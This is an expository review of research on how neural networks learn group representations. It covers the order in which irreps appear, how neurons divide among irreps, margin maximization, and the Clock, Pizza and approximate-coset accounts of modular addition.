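However, they also changed the training settings between lengths. The initial scale of the weights rose ten-thousandfold, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ for two elements to 2 × 10⁻³ for five, and the learning rate doubled after the first condition. Keeping the scale fixed would have been hard because the time a neuron takes to activate is proportional to 1/‖θ‖ for two elements but to 1/‖θ‖⁴ for five, where ‖θ‖ is the neuron's starting size. For a starting size of 0.001, these factors are a thousand and a trillion.

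Changing the scale can lengthen or shorten a delay on its own, so the growing gap can't measure the strength of the dimension effect. The ratio of the two learning times would be a better measure. If the neurons start at equal sizes and already point in the right directions, the two-dimensional irrep should take 1.41, 2, 2.83 and 4 times as long to learn as the sign irrep in the four conditions. The experiment also covered only one group, with one pair of irreps to compare.

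The clearest staircases in the same paper come from encodings that Marchetti and colleagues designed to produce them. They chose the Fourier coefficients first and then calculated the encoding, usually making each coefficient a multiple of the identity matrix. They spaced the strengths widely because networks tend to learn irreps of similar power together. They also found that clean steps appeared more reliably when small irreps had much more power than large ones. These runs are good evidence that networks learn irreps one at a time in the order of the scores, but weak evidence that dimension affects the order, because the small irreps were also the stronger ones. An encoding that made the two-dimensional irrep of D3 stronger than the sign irrep by a factor of 1.2 would separate the two explanations, because at k = 2 the theory then predicts that the network learns the larger irrep first.

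### Which activation functions produce the same behaviour?

The score depends on a product of k different inputs, which a neuron obtains from the kth-power term of its activation function. Many smooth activation functions contain such terms in their Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of powers of its input. Tanh, an S-shaped curve, expands to z − z³/3 plus higher odd powers, so it has no squared term. GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU, has a squared term but no cubic one.

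Tanh should therefore behave like the theory's polynomials on inputs of three elements, and GeLU on inputs of two. Marchetti and colleagues found both behaviours in networks trained on a cyclic group. When they instead gave tanh two elements and GeLU three, the networks appeared to learn several irreps more or less together. Linear networks failed to learn the task.

For tanh with two elements, the frequencies might not separate because the cube of x + y contains the term 3x²y, which involves both inputs. If x is a wave of frequency m, its square contains a wave of frequency 2m. The term is then useful only if the neuron has frequency m in one input list and 2m in the other two lists, so learning one frequency alone no longer works. Marchetti and colleagues don't analyse this case and leave the alternative strategy for future work.

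ReLU networks also learned irreps in a similar order to the polynomial networks. This is encouraging for the comparison with the 2023 experiments, but the Taylor series doesn't explain the similarity. Since all irreps of a cyclic group have dimension one, these runs test whether learning is stepwise and follows the strength of the encoding, but not whether other activation functions preserve the preference for small dimensions.

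### Does a predicted order amount to strong universality?

Marchetti and colleagues base their claim to have established a form of strong universality on this preference for small irreps. They add that earlier experiments had difficulty detecting the order of learning because the effect is subtle when k = 2.

The explanation for the earlier results is plausible for the larger irreps of $S_5$. At k = 2, the four-dimensional irreps lead the five-dimensional ones by only 12%, and an encoding that made the five-dimensional irreps 4% stronger would reverse the order. But experiments with two elements can barely distinguish a small effect from none, and the dimension test includes longer products only for D3. Products of three elements in $A_5$ would be a more demanding test. The three-dimensional irreps should lead the four-dimensional one by a factor of 1.33 and the five-dimensional one by a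 factor of 1.67, and there are only 216,000 possible inputs.

Theorem 4.1 identifies only the next irrep, so the claim about order also depends on the assumption that active neurons stay with their irrep. Marchetti and colleagues prove that the product term in the network's output never pulls a neuron towards another irrep, so only the unwanted terms could. In their experiments, neurons stayed more concentrated on one irrep when the starting weights were smaller.

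Ties are a more serious limitation. The theorem requires the irreps to have different scores. Almost every possible encoding meets this condition, but one-hot encodings, the most common kind, often don't. They produce ties whenever two irreps that aren't conjugates have the same value of Cn, which happens in $S_5$, $A_5$ and the symmetry group of every regular polygon except the triangle (D3). For one-hot encodings, the theory therefore usually predicts only that smaller irreps come before larger ones, and the order among tied irreps depends on the random initialisation.

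Even a fully determined order of learning wouldn't establish strong universality in the original sense, which is about finished networks. The theory implies that sufficiently wide networks finish with the same irreps, but only because they learn all of them. The MLPs trained on $S_5$ in 2023 ended with between two and four of the six irreps, and the theorem doesn't determine when a network stops learning new ones. Learning the same irreps also doesn't guarantee the same circuits. With one-hot inputs, each coefficient is an identity matrix that stretches all directions equally, so neurons in different networks can use different directions within an irrep and have the same utility.

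Finally, Theorem 4.1 identifies the highest peak of the utility, but each dormant neuron only moves uphill from its random starting point. In Tian's closely related energy function, every non-trivial irrep has its own peaks, which are disconnected from one another. A neuron that starts on the slope of a large irrep's peak can therefore stay with that irrep, even though the sign peak is higher. It will then usually activate later than a neuron at the sign peak, so a network can learn sign first and still use most of its neurons for larger irreps.

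## When do larger representations win instead?

He et al. report that in a wide network trained on $S_4$, the group of reorderings of four objects, the smallest irreps end up with the fewest neurons. They also calculate that a single neuron can score higher with a small irrep than with a large one, which seems to predict the opposite. They attribute the result to large irreps already holding most of a neuron's weight before training begins.

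### One irrep and one direction per neuron

The network has squaring neurons and one-hot inputs, and it trains on the whole multiplication table with a loss based on probabilities. In the first stage of training, each neuron's three weight vectors keep length 1, so only their directions can change. A small scaling factor, fixed during this stage, reduces every neuron's output. In the second stage, the weight vectors stay fixed and only the scaling factor grows.

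Since the outputs are tiny in the first stage, the network gives every answer almost the same probability, whatever its neurons compute. The error that a neuron responds to therefore hardly changes, and the neurons train almost independently of one another. After removing the trivial irrep from the lists, each neuron moves uphill on the energy

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{|G|^2}\sum_{a,b}\theta^1(a)\,\theta^2(b)\,\xi(ab).$$

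With products of two elements and one-hot inputs, this is proportional to a dormant neuron's utility before the network has learned anything.

He and colleagues' theorem that each neuron ends with one irrep and a rank-one coefficient has a concrete meaning. If the irrep ρ is real, there are three vectors u, v and w such that

$$\theta^1(a)\propto w^{\top}\rho(a)\,v,\qquad \theta^2(b)\propto v^{\top}\rho(b)\,u,\qquad \xi(c)\propto w^{\top}\rho(c)\,u .$$

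The two input lists share the vector v. Each entry of ρ(a)ρ(b) is a sum of products, one for each coordinate in the middle. A neuron of this form supplies one of those products, so other neurons have to supply the rest. Marchetti and colleagues point out that this is essentially the structure Wu and colleagues described with ρ-sets. Applying the matrices of a finite group to any vector generates such a set, though it may contain as many vectors as the group has elements.

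The reason for the compression to rank one is visible in the energy. The proof describes every point where a neuron could come to rest with positive energy, and this description implies that the energy there is

$$\Omega=\frac{|G|^{-3/2}}{\sqrt{\sum_\rho C_\rho\,d_\rho\,r_\rho}},$$

where $d_\rho$ is the dimension of an irrep, $r_\rho$ is the rank of the neuron's coefficient there, and the sum counts each conjugate pair once. ($C_\rho$ is 1 for real irreps and 2 for others, as before.) Take a three-dimensional real irrep, and set the highest energy of the sign irrep to 1. A rank-one coefficient then gives an energy of 0.58, and a rank-three coefficient gives 0.33. Mixing sign with the rank-one coefficient gives 0.5, which is lower than either would give alone.

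He and colleagues show that each of these mixed or higher-rank resting points is a saddle, with at least one direction that leads further up, so a random start has probability zero of ending on one. They use a different argument for negative energies. For each irrep, the differences in squared size between the three lists are all multiplied by the same factor, which grows without limit if the energy stays negative. The lists have fixed length, which keeps the differences bounded, so a neuron could come to rest at a negative energy only if the differences were exactly zero at the start. This also has probability zero.

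The theorem describes the limit of infinite training time under a simplified loss. If the output scale is small enough, the training paths under the simplified and real losses stay close for any fixed length of time, but this doesn't strictly extend the theorem to infinite training with the real loss. The experiments suggest the simplification is reasonable. On the 21-element group $C_7\rtimes C_3$, the neurons settled on single irreps, their coefficients approached rank one, and the network reached 100% accuracy.

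### A lower ceiling but a larger starting share

For a single irrep and a rank-one coefficient, the highest possible energy is proportional to $d^{-1/2}$, the same penalty that the utility calculation gives for products of two elements. He and colleagues also mention a scaling of $d^{-3/2}$ in passing, but this appears to be a slip. Each of the three coefficients scales in size as $d^{-1/2}$, so their product scales as $d^{-3/2}$, but the energy formula multiplies that product by $d$.

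At the start, each list points in a random direction in a space with one dimension per group element, so on average its squared length is spread evenly over all |G| dimensions. An irrep of dimension d takes up d² of these dimensions, so its average share of the squared length is d²/|G|. For $S_4$, which has 24 elements, this gives the following values.

| Irrep of $S_4$ | Dimension | Highest energy (sign = 1) | Average share of starting weight |
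|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | 0.71 | 4/24 (16.7%) |
| Standard | 3 | 0.58 | 9/24 (37.5%) |
| Standard times sign | 3 | 0.58 | 9/24 (37.5%) |

The trivial irrep has the remaining 1/24.

The share of neurons that learned an irrep increased with its dimension, which is consistent with the last column but not the one before it. He and colleagues conclude that the geometry of the random start matters more than the height of the energy peaks. They support this with the experiment and a heuristic argument but don't prove it. Their main result guarantees that each neuron learns some irrep but doesn't give the probability of each one, which they list as an open problem for groups with larger irreps.

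The network needs the larger irreps because sign and the two-dimensional irrep together can't separate the identity from the three reorderings that swap two pairs of objects. With only these two, the network could never narrow the answer to fewer than four candidates. But this need can't explain the result, because the neurons train almost independently in the first stage and don't respond to what the others haven't learned.

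### Why a lower peak can collect more neurons

A large irrep can keep a neuron only if its lower peak is a local maximum. Kunin and colleagues claim that only the strongest frequency has local maxima, which would rule this out, but they assert that step in their proof without deriving it. The second derivatives that He and colleagues calculate show that, at a peak for one irrep, moving a little weight to any other irrep lowers the energy.

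The two papers constrain the weights differently, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. Kunin and colleagues fix the combined squared size of the three lists, while He and colleagues fix the size of each list. Suppose that a neuron divides its squared weight between two irreps in the same proportion in each list, with a share q on the second. If the coefficients are already rank one and aligned, its utility under either constraint is proportional to

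$$A\,(1-q)^{3/2}+B\,q^{3/2},$$

where A and B are the heights of the two peaks. Near q = 0, the loss from the first term is proportional to q, while the gain from the second is proportional to q^{3/2}, which is much smaller. The first peak is therefore a local maximum even if B is far larger than A. Moving weight in only one of the lists is no better, because the second irrep then contributes nothing.

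The claim that there are no other local maxima does hold when utility is a product of two changeable lists. The gain is then also proportional to q, and the stronger feature always attracts the neuron. This covers the linear networks that Kunin and colleagues study. It also covers their simple linear transformer, because although its utility has three factors, one is a single number shared by all the features.

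For a neuron that moves from a three-dimensional irrep of $S_4$ to sign, the formula gives these values:

| Share of weight on sign | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility (sign peak = 1) | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 |

The lowest point is where sign has 25% of the combined weight of sign and the three-dimensional irrep. A neuron below that share moves back to the three-dimensional irrep, although the sign peak is much higher. The average starting shares are 1/24 for sign and 9/24 for the three-dimensional irrep, so sign has only 10% of their combined weight.

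The same calculation works for any pair of real irreps with one-hot inputs. If the larger irrep has dimension $d_1$ and the smaller has dimension $d_2$, the smaller one needs more than $d_2/(d_1+d_2)$ of their combined weight to win. Its average starting share is only $d_2^2/(d_1^2+d_2^2)$, which is always less. The energy penalty lowers the share that the smaller irrep needs, but random initialization lowers its starting share by more.

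This inference greatly simplifies the real starting point. A random 3 × 3 coefficient isn't rank one, so only part of the 37.5% lies in the direction that remains in the final coefficient, and the coefficients of the three lists aren't aligned with one another. These numbers therefore probably overstate the advantage of large irreps. The argument from He and colleagues has the same weakness, because it compares the total size of each coefficient even though the final coefficient keeps only one direction.

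The simplified calculation also predicts that longer products will increase the delay between small and large irreps without causing many more neurons to learn the small ones. For a product of k elements, the exponents of 3/2 become (k + 1)/2 and the dimension penalty becomes steeper, but these changes cancel and the dividing point remains $d_2/(d_1+d_2)$. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

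### Can small irreps come first while large ones get more neurons?

The utility argument of Marchetti and colleagues and the result of He and colleagues concern different quantities, and they rest on different training setups.

| | Training from very small weights | Training with lists of fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a neuron's weights | starts near zero and grows | fixed while the neuron learns its irrep |
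| Error that guides an inactive neuron | changes whenever other neurons activate | hardly changes |
| Main question | which irrep appears next | which irrep each neuron ends with |
| Result | small irreps first, with one-hot inputs | more neurons for large irreps in $S_4$ |

He and colleagues' first stage can't test the order in which a network learns irreps, because it fixes the size of every neuron, so none can activate before another. Their analysis of the second stage doesn't test it either, because it gives all the neurons the same growing scale, which amplifies every irrep in the output together.

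These results could be reconciled if most neurons turn towards large irreps, while the few that turn towards small ones activate sooner. This is an inference, not a published result. It is plausible because dormant neurons in the other theory initially climb essentially the same landscape, so a random start should divide them among the irreps roughly as He and colleagues observed. The differences in utility would matter later, when the neurons grow.

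For $S_4$, suppose that all neurons start at the same size and already point towards their peaks. If sign neurons take one unit of time to activate, two-dimensional neurons take 1.41 and three-dimensional neurons take 1.73. By the time a sign neuron has grown from size 0.001 to size 1, a three-dimensional neuron has only reached about 0.0024. A few sign neurons could therefore shape the output while the three-dimensional neurons, though much more numerous, still contribute almost nothing.

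Differences in starting size are unlikely to reverse this order. A neuron for $S_4$ has 72 weights, so starting sizes typically vary by about 8%, and a three-dimensional neuron would need to start about 73% larger to catch up. Turning is a more serious complication, because a squaring neuron spends a substantial part of its wait turning. Under the simplified formula, a neuron with 37.5% of its weight on a three-dimensional irrep initially gets a utility of 0.13 from that irrep. For this neuron to turn toward sign instead, sign would need at least 12.5% of the weight, and at that share it would contribute only 0.04. A neuron that turns toward sign may therefore start more slowly and lose some of its advantage.

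The D3 results fit the reconciliation. The two-dimensional irrep starts with four times as much weight as the sign irrep on average, yet the sign irrep appeared first when Marchetti and colleagues trained from very small weights. However, they tracked the power of each irrep, not the number of neurons that had turned towards it, so the experiment confirms only half of the proposed explanation.

The $S_5$ network that Chughtai and colleagues took apart also learned sign first and gave it few neurons. The actual numbers don't match the starting weights, though:

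| Irrep of $S_5$ | Average share of starting weight | Neurons in proportion (of 128) | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.8% | 1 | 7 |
| Standard | 13.3% | 17 | 119 |
| Standard times sign | 13.3% | 17 | 0 |
| Each five-dimensional irrep | 20.8% | 27 | 0 |
| Six-dimensional | 30% | 38 | 0 |

None of the 50 networks in that study learned the six-dimensional irrep, even though it has the most starting weight. Those networks were much narrower than the ones in He and colleagues' experiment and were trained under different conditions, and either difference might matter. Still, the $S_4$ result, in which larger irreps get more neurons, can't hold in general.

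One could test the reconciliation directly by training a wide network on $S_4$ from very small weights and recording which irrep each neuron turns towards and when it activates. If the reconciliation is right, many neurons will turn towards three-dimensional irreps, and the few sign neurons will activate early. If the three-dimensional neurons activated first, the head start from their initial weights would have outweighed the higher utility of sign.

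### Choosing between irreps of the same size

In addition modulo an odd number, all the non-trivial frequencies have the same energy ceiling and the same average starting weight, so only the random starting weights can determine which one a neuron learns. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace the outcome to the magnitude of each frequency in the neuron's starting weights and how well its phases initially fit together.

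Both inputs use the same weights in this network, so the phases fit when the output wave's phase is twice the input wave's. A frequency grows fastest when its phases already fit, and a large mismatch can delay its growth until the phases have shifted to fit.

The later work by He and colleagues isolates the role of magnitude by assuming that all the phases fit from the start and that each frequency has the same magnitude α in the input and output lists. Every magnitude then follows an equation of the form

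$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=c\,\alpha^2-\lambda(t)\,\alpha ,$$

where c is a constant and λ(t), which keeps the lists at length 1, is the same for all non-trivial frequencies. The ratio of two magnitudes therefore changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_2}=c\,(\alpha_1-\alpha_2).$$

The frequency that starts largest moves further ahead, and the theorem shows that the others become exponentially small relative to it. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. With ordinary random initialization, the phases aren't yet aligned, so the frequency with the largest initial magnitude isn't guaranteed to win.

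This selection happens separately in each neuron, so its effect on the whole network depends on width. For commutative groups without real non-trivial irreps, He and colleagues prove that a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the non-trivial irreps, so a wide network should cover all the frequencies. In the modular-addition paper, He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, and the neurons covered all 11 pairs of frequencies. Such networks would learn the same set of frequencies, even though chance determines which one each neuron learns.

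Neurons learning frequencies independently doesn't fully explain the results for the MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. If each of the 128 neurons had learned one of the 56 frequencies at random, about 50 frequencies would have had at least one neuron, but the networks learned only 10 to 15. Training must have concentrated the neurons on fewer frequencies or removed some frequencies after neurons had begun to learn them.

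In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the frequencies in a network's embeddings as it trained on modular addition and found that only a few survived. Frequencies with a strong initial signal and a large initial gradient were more likely to survive. More frequencies survived when the embeddings had more dimensions, which suggests that limited capacity is one reason the others disappear.

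Starting weight can also determine which of two equal-sized irreps wins in a non-commutative group, as Jeong and colleagues showed in experiments with the standard and standard times sign irreps of $S_5$. But standard won all their ordinary runs, so something else also favours it. The energy ceiling can't be the reason, because it is the same for both.

### What remains at the end of training

A network doesn't necessarily keep the irreps it learns early. Weight decay penalises the total squared size of the weights, so it continues to act after the network fits its training examples. The modular-addition paper describes grokking in three stages. In the first, the network memorises the training examples through an imperfect version of the lottery ticket mechanism. In the other two, weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the weights into the sparse set of waves needed for unseen examples.

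With squaring neurons, weight decay favours fewer active neurons because a neuron's output grows with the cube of its size, while its penalty grows only with the square. A neuron of size 2 can produce the same output as eight identical neurons of size 1, but its penalty is 4 instead of 8. The network can reduce the penalty this way only while it has enough neurons to cancel their unwanted terms. With ReLU neurons, output and penalty both grow with the square of the size, so this particular advantage disappears.

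Another way to study the final network is to ask which solution has the largest margin. The margin is the smallest lead of the right answer over any wrong answer, across all inputs, for a given total size of weights. It matters because once a network gets every example right, further training on a loss based on probabilities tends to increase it. *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) analysed squaring networks with a penalty on the sum of the cubed neuron sizes. Dividing an output among several neurons does not increase this penalty.

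"Feature emergence via margin maximization: case studies in algebraic tasks" proves that in networks with the largest margin for modular addition, each neuron has a single frequency and the network as a whole uses every non-trivial frequency. The paper extends the result to groups whose irreducible representations (irreps) are all real and whose characters meet a further condition, which holds for $S_4$ and $S_5$. In these groups too, each neuron belongs to one irrep, and the network uses every non-trivial irrep.

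The energy ceilings make it possible to work out how much weight each irrep gets in this solution. To give every wrong answer the same score, the network has to add the characters in proportion to their dimensions. Producing one unit of a character costs an amount proportional to $d^{3/2}$, so the total cost of an irrep is proportional to $d^{5/2}$. For $S_4$, sign gets 2.6% of the weight, the two-dimensional irrep 15%, and each three-dimensional irrep 41%. (These are shares of the summed cubed sizes, not of the number of neurons.)

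These shares are close to the average starting shares, but for a different reason. A large irrep starts with more weight because it takes up more directions. It has more weight in the maximum-margin solution because the network needs more of its character and that character takes more weight to produce.

For $S_5$, the same calculation gives the six-dimensional irrep a third of the weight and the sign irrep only 0.4%. The 2023 networks were far from this solution, since they never learned the six-dimensional irrep. Limited width is one likely reason, because they had less than a third as many neurons as Wu and colleagues' complete circuit for that irrep. Ordinary weight decay also differs from the penalty in the theorem. Training a sufficiently wide $S_5$ network under each penalty would show whether the missing irrep results from limited width or from the form of weight decay.

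## Do different networks solve group tasks with the same algorithm?

Two networks can learn different irreps and still use them in the same way. To test whether they do, Chughtai and colleagues analysed MLPs and transformers they had trained on seven groups, with four seeds for each pairing of architecture and group. They measured how much of the embeddings' variance belongs to the irreps each network had learned. They then recalculated the loss twice, once with only the components their matrix algorithm predicts for those irreps and once without them. The table shows some of the averages over the seeds.

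| Group and architecture | Embedding variance in learned irreps | Loss on unseen examples | Loss with only the predicted components | Loss without them (training examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$, MLP | 99.5% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 5.95 |
| $C_{118}$, transformer | 94.1% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.255 | 15.9 |
| $D_{59}$, MLP | 99.7% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 |
| $S_5$, MLP | 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11.7 |
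| $S_5$, transformer | 99.8% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.8 |
| $S_6$, MLP | 99.7% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.2 |
| $A_5$, MLP | 99.0% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 |

The last column is the strongest evidence. Without these components, the networks do worse than guessing evenly among the possible answers, which gives a loss of 4.7 for $C_{113}$ and 6.6 for $S_6$. This is true for all seven groups and both architectures.

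The embedding figures are harder to interpret because the share expected by chance differs between groups. The irreps that the $S_6$ MLPs learned cover on average only 11% of the available directions, so random embeddings would have about 11% of their variance in those directions. For the $A_5$ MLPs, which learned most of their group's irreps, the figure is 74%. An observed share of 99% is therefore much further above chance for $S_6$ than for $A_5$.

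The fourth column shows a difference between the groups that is not visible in the averages of the other columns. Keeping only the predicted components lowers the loss for $S_5$, $S_6$ and $A_5$, as expected if the rest is noise, but raises it for both cyclic groups. In the $C_{118}$ transformers, the loss rises to 0.255, which means a probability of about 77% for the right answer instead of almost 100%. Something outside the predicted components must be helping these networks.

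Like the earlier removal experiments on $S_5$, the test can't distinguish the matrix algorithm from the coset and ρ-set accounts. It is stronger evidence that networks learn the same features than that they follow the same steps. The first serious challenge to a shared algorithm came from networks with identical features.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two procedures that begin and end the same way. They call the one that Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already discovered the Clock. At a frequency ω, it places the inputs a and b on a circle at angles ωa and ωb, multiplies their coordinates to find the point at angle ω(a + b), and gives each candidate answer c the score cos ω(a + b − c).

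The Pizza replaces the multiplication with an average.

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Find the midpoint between them.
3. Double the midpoint's angle, using absolute values.
4. Score the candidates by comparing their points with the result.

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so the inputs to 9 + 5 lie at 270° and 150°. Their midpoint lies at 210°, halfway between the centre and the edge. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, which is the position of 2. For 1 + 1, the midpoint lies at 30°, and doubling this also gives 60°. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. The points closer to this line than to the line for any other sum form two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

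For the doubling, the network can use the approximation

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,$$

where t is the midpoint's angle. The two sides differ by at most 0.17, and ReLU neurons can supply the absolute values, as they do in the sign circuit. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of one MLP and found 44 hidden units that together approximate the same function for a single circle, much more accurately than these two terms do.

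The Pizza's score for c is the one that Yip, Agrawal and Gross later derived for ReLU neurons:

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the inputs are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre. This is true of both 9 and 3, which add up to 0, and 10 and 4, which add up to 2, so the Pizza can't distinguish these pairs at this frequency.

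Besides using several frequencies, the networks had a partial remedy for this weakness. They embedded the inputs on a further circle at twice the frequency, whose contribution to the score is

$$-\cos\omega(a-b)\,\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

The factor in front is 1 when the inputs are opposite, which is where the first circle fails. It is −1 when the inputs are equal, so the extra circle counts against the right answer there. One network depended on such a circle most early in training. After 600 epochs, removing it lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In a fully trained network, removing all the extra circles lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

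### Telling the two procedures apart

The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the scores, whereas in the Clock algorithm the effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues call the similarity of these effects gradient symmetricity. It was 99.4% in a transformer with attention held constant and 33.4% in an ordinary one.

Their second measure, distance irrelevance, is higher when the right answer's score depends less on a − b. It is the average standard deviation of that score among pairs with the same difference, divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. Distance irrelevance is zero for a pure Pizza with one frequency, because pairs with the same difference all have the same score. It was 0.17 and 0.85 for the two transformers.

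Removing all but one of the circles from the embeddings made the contrast clearer. The constant-attention network then failed completely at certain values of a − b, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, while the ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with 75.4% for the Clock formula.

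The decisive architectural choice is attention, the part of a transformer that mixes information from different positions in the input. It normally computes the mixing weights from the inputs. A weight that depends on one input can then multiply a vector that depends on the other, which lets the network perform the Clock's multiplication. If the weights are constant, attention only adds the embeddings. Zhong and colleagues varied attention continuously from constant to ordinary and found a sharp transition from Pizza to Clock.

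Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention before the Clock became the usual solution. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its ordinary layers more than its attention. In line with this, after several attempts they obtained a Pizza in a very wide transformer with fully ordinary attention. One network showed both patterns at different times. Its scores looked Pizza-like early in training, and that pattern then faded.

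Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular embeddings. The embeddings of the others traced lines or three-dimensional loops. MLPs that concatenated the two embeddings behaved very differently from MLPs that added them. These results were discouraging for anyone hoping to transfer an explanation from one network to another, since the task, the data and often the embeddings were the same.

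### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that these are different implementations of one algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections. Programmers can implement it with different data structures, and the resulting machine code may have little in common, but the algorithm is the same.

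The algorithm they propose generalises the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split one calculation into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, we can identify any hour on a twelve-hour clock from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. We can therefore add 9 and 5 on the clock by adding their remainders separately.

| | Remainder on division by 3 | Remainder on division by 4 |
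|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 |
| Hours that fit | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 2, 6, 10 |

Only 2 appears in both lists. Each list is a coset, and the theorem guarantees that the two cosets share exactly one member.

A neuron with the right frequency can detect such a remainder. On the twelve-hour clock, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three hours. It equals 1 at hours 0, 3, 6 and 9 and −½ at all other hours, so it separates the multiples of 3 from the rest. In the terms used earlier, frequency 4 is an unfaithful irrep, and the multiples of 3 are its kernel.

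On a thirteen-hour clock this no longer works, because 13 is prime and the group has no useful subgroups. A wave of frequency 4 has the values 1, 0.89, 0.57 and 0.12 at hours 0, 3, 6 and 9. It is also positive at 10, 7 and 4, and negative at the remaining six hours. The seven positive hours can be listed as 9, 6, 3, 0, 10, 7, 4, where each is ten hours after the one before. McCracken and colleagues call a run of this kind an approximate coset, because the wave has similar values at neighbouring hours in the list, whereas it would have the same value at every member of a coset.

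For a wave of frequency 4, the step is ten hours because each step must advance the wave by a thirteenth of a turn, and 4 × 10 = 40 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. Reordering the hours by this step turns the wave into one of frequency 1. Reordering each neuron's inputs by the step that matches its frequency makes neurons from an MLP, a Clock network and a Pizza network look much alike, even if their original frequencies differ.

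In the proposed algorithm, a network picks a few frequencies, tests at each one which approximate cosets the answer belongs to, and adds up the evidence. McCracken and colleagues also calculate how many frequencies this takes. They assume that the network chooses m frequencies at random from those available for a clock with n hours and gives each the same strength. With a probability of at least q, the right answer then leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

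$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2q)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For an even chance of success (q = ½) and a lead of at least a tenth of the highest possible score (δ = 0.1), four frequencies are enough for a clock with 113 hours, and twelve are enough for a clock with a million. The exact theorem gives similar growth, since a number n has at most about log n prime factors.

### How well do the networks fit this description?

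McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies a network learned grew roughly as the logarithm of the cyclic group's size. This held for MLPs and for transformers with constant and ordinary attention, across very different sizes, including prime, composite and highly composite ones. The transformers in the seven-group test fit this pattern, learning three or four frequencies on $C_{113}$, though the MLPs in that test learned 10 to 15.

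In a more demanding test, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons in MLPs of one to four layers with idealised ones, whose inputs were sums of waves fitted to the original neurons' inputs. Each wave depended on only a or only b. The networks kept their perfect accuracy for a wide range of training settings. This result isn't trivial, because in the first layer the fit describes a neuron's response to all 3,481 pairs of inputs on a 59-hour clock with just one frequency and a few other numbers. Transformers passed a similar test, but fitting their later layers also required waves that depend on a + b.

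One-layer MLPs with one-hot inputs are an exception to the logarithmic count. They learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this drop but can't explain it.

The evidence that the networks approximate the remainder theorem, rather than simply combining frequencies, is weaker. The best evidence comes from a clock with 66 hours, where exact cosets exist and all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce them. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to learn the exact theorem on such clocks, but many learned only one suitable frequency, along with others that give no exact cosets. Neurons with either kind of frequency behaved in essentially the same way.

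The networks' method also differs mathematically from the exact theorem, in which one remainder leaves several candidates and another is needed to eliminate all but one. On a clock with a prime number of hours, a single frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, though only by a tiny margin, and adding the scores from other frequencies widens that margin.

McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets appear in networks trained on any group. They tested cyclic groups themselves and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for permutation groups. They did not test groups between these extremes, such as $C_7\rtimes C_3$.

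### The shapes that activations trace

The second reply, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), compares groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues collected all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and recorded the sums these neurons compute before the activation function, for every pair of inputs on a 59-hour clock. Each pair corresponds to one point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the 3,481 points together form a shape.

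Trigonometry limits what this shape can be. With θ and θ′ as the angles of the two inputs, suppose that each neuron computes cos(θ + φ) + cos(θ′ + φ′), where φ and φ′ are its own phases. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the expression becomes

$$(\cos\theta+\cos\theta')\cos\phi-(\sin\theta+\sin\theta')\sin\phi .$$

The neuron depends on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets, whatever its phase. These sums are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the Pizza, so the shape is a flat disc. If the phases vary independently, the neurons together preserve all four of cos θ, sin θ, cos θ′ and sin θ′. Each input can then go around its own circle, so the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the two pairs of coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

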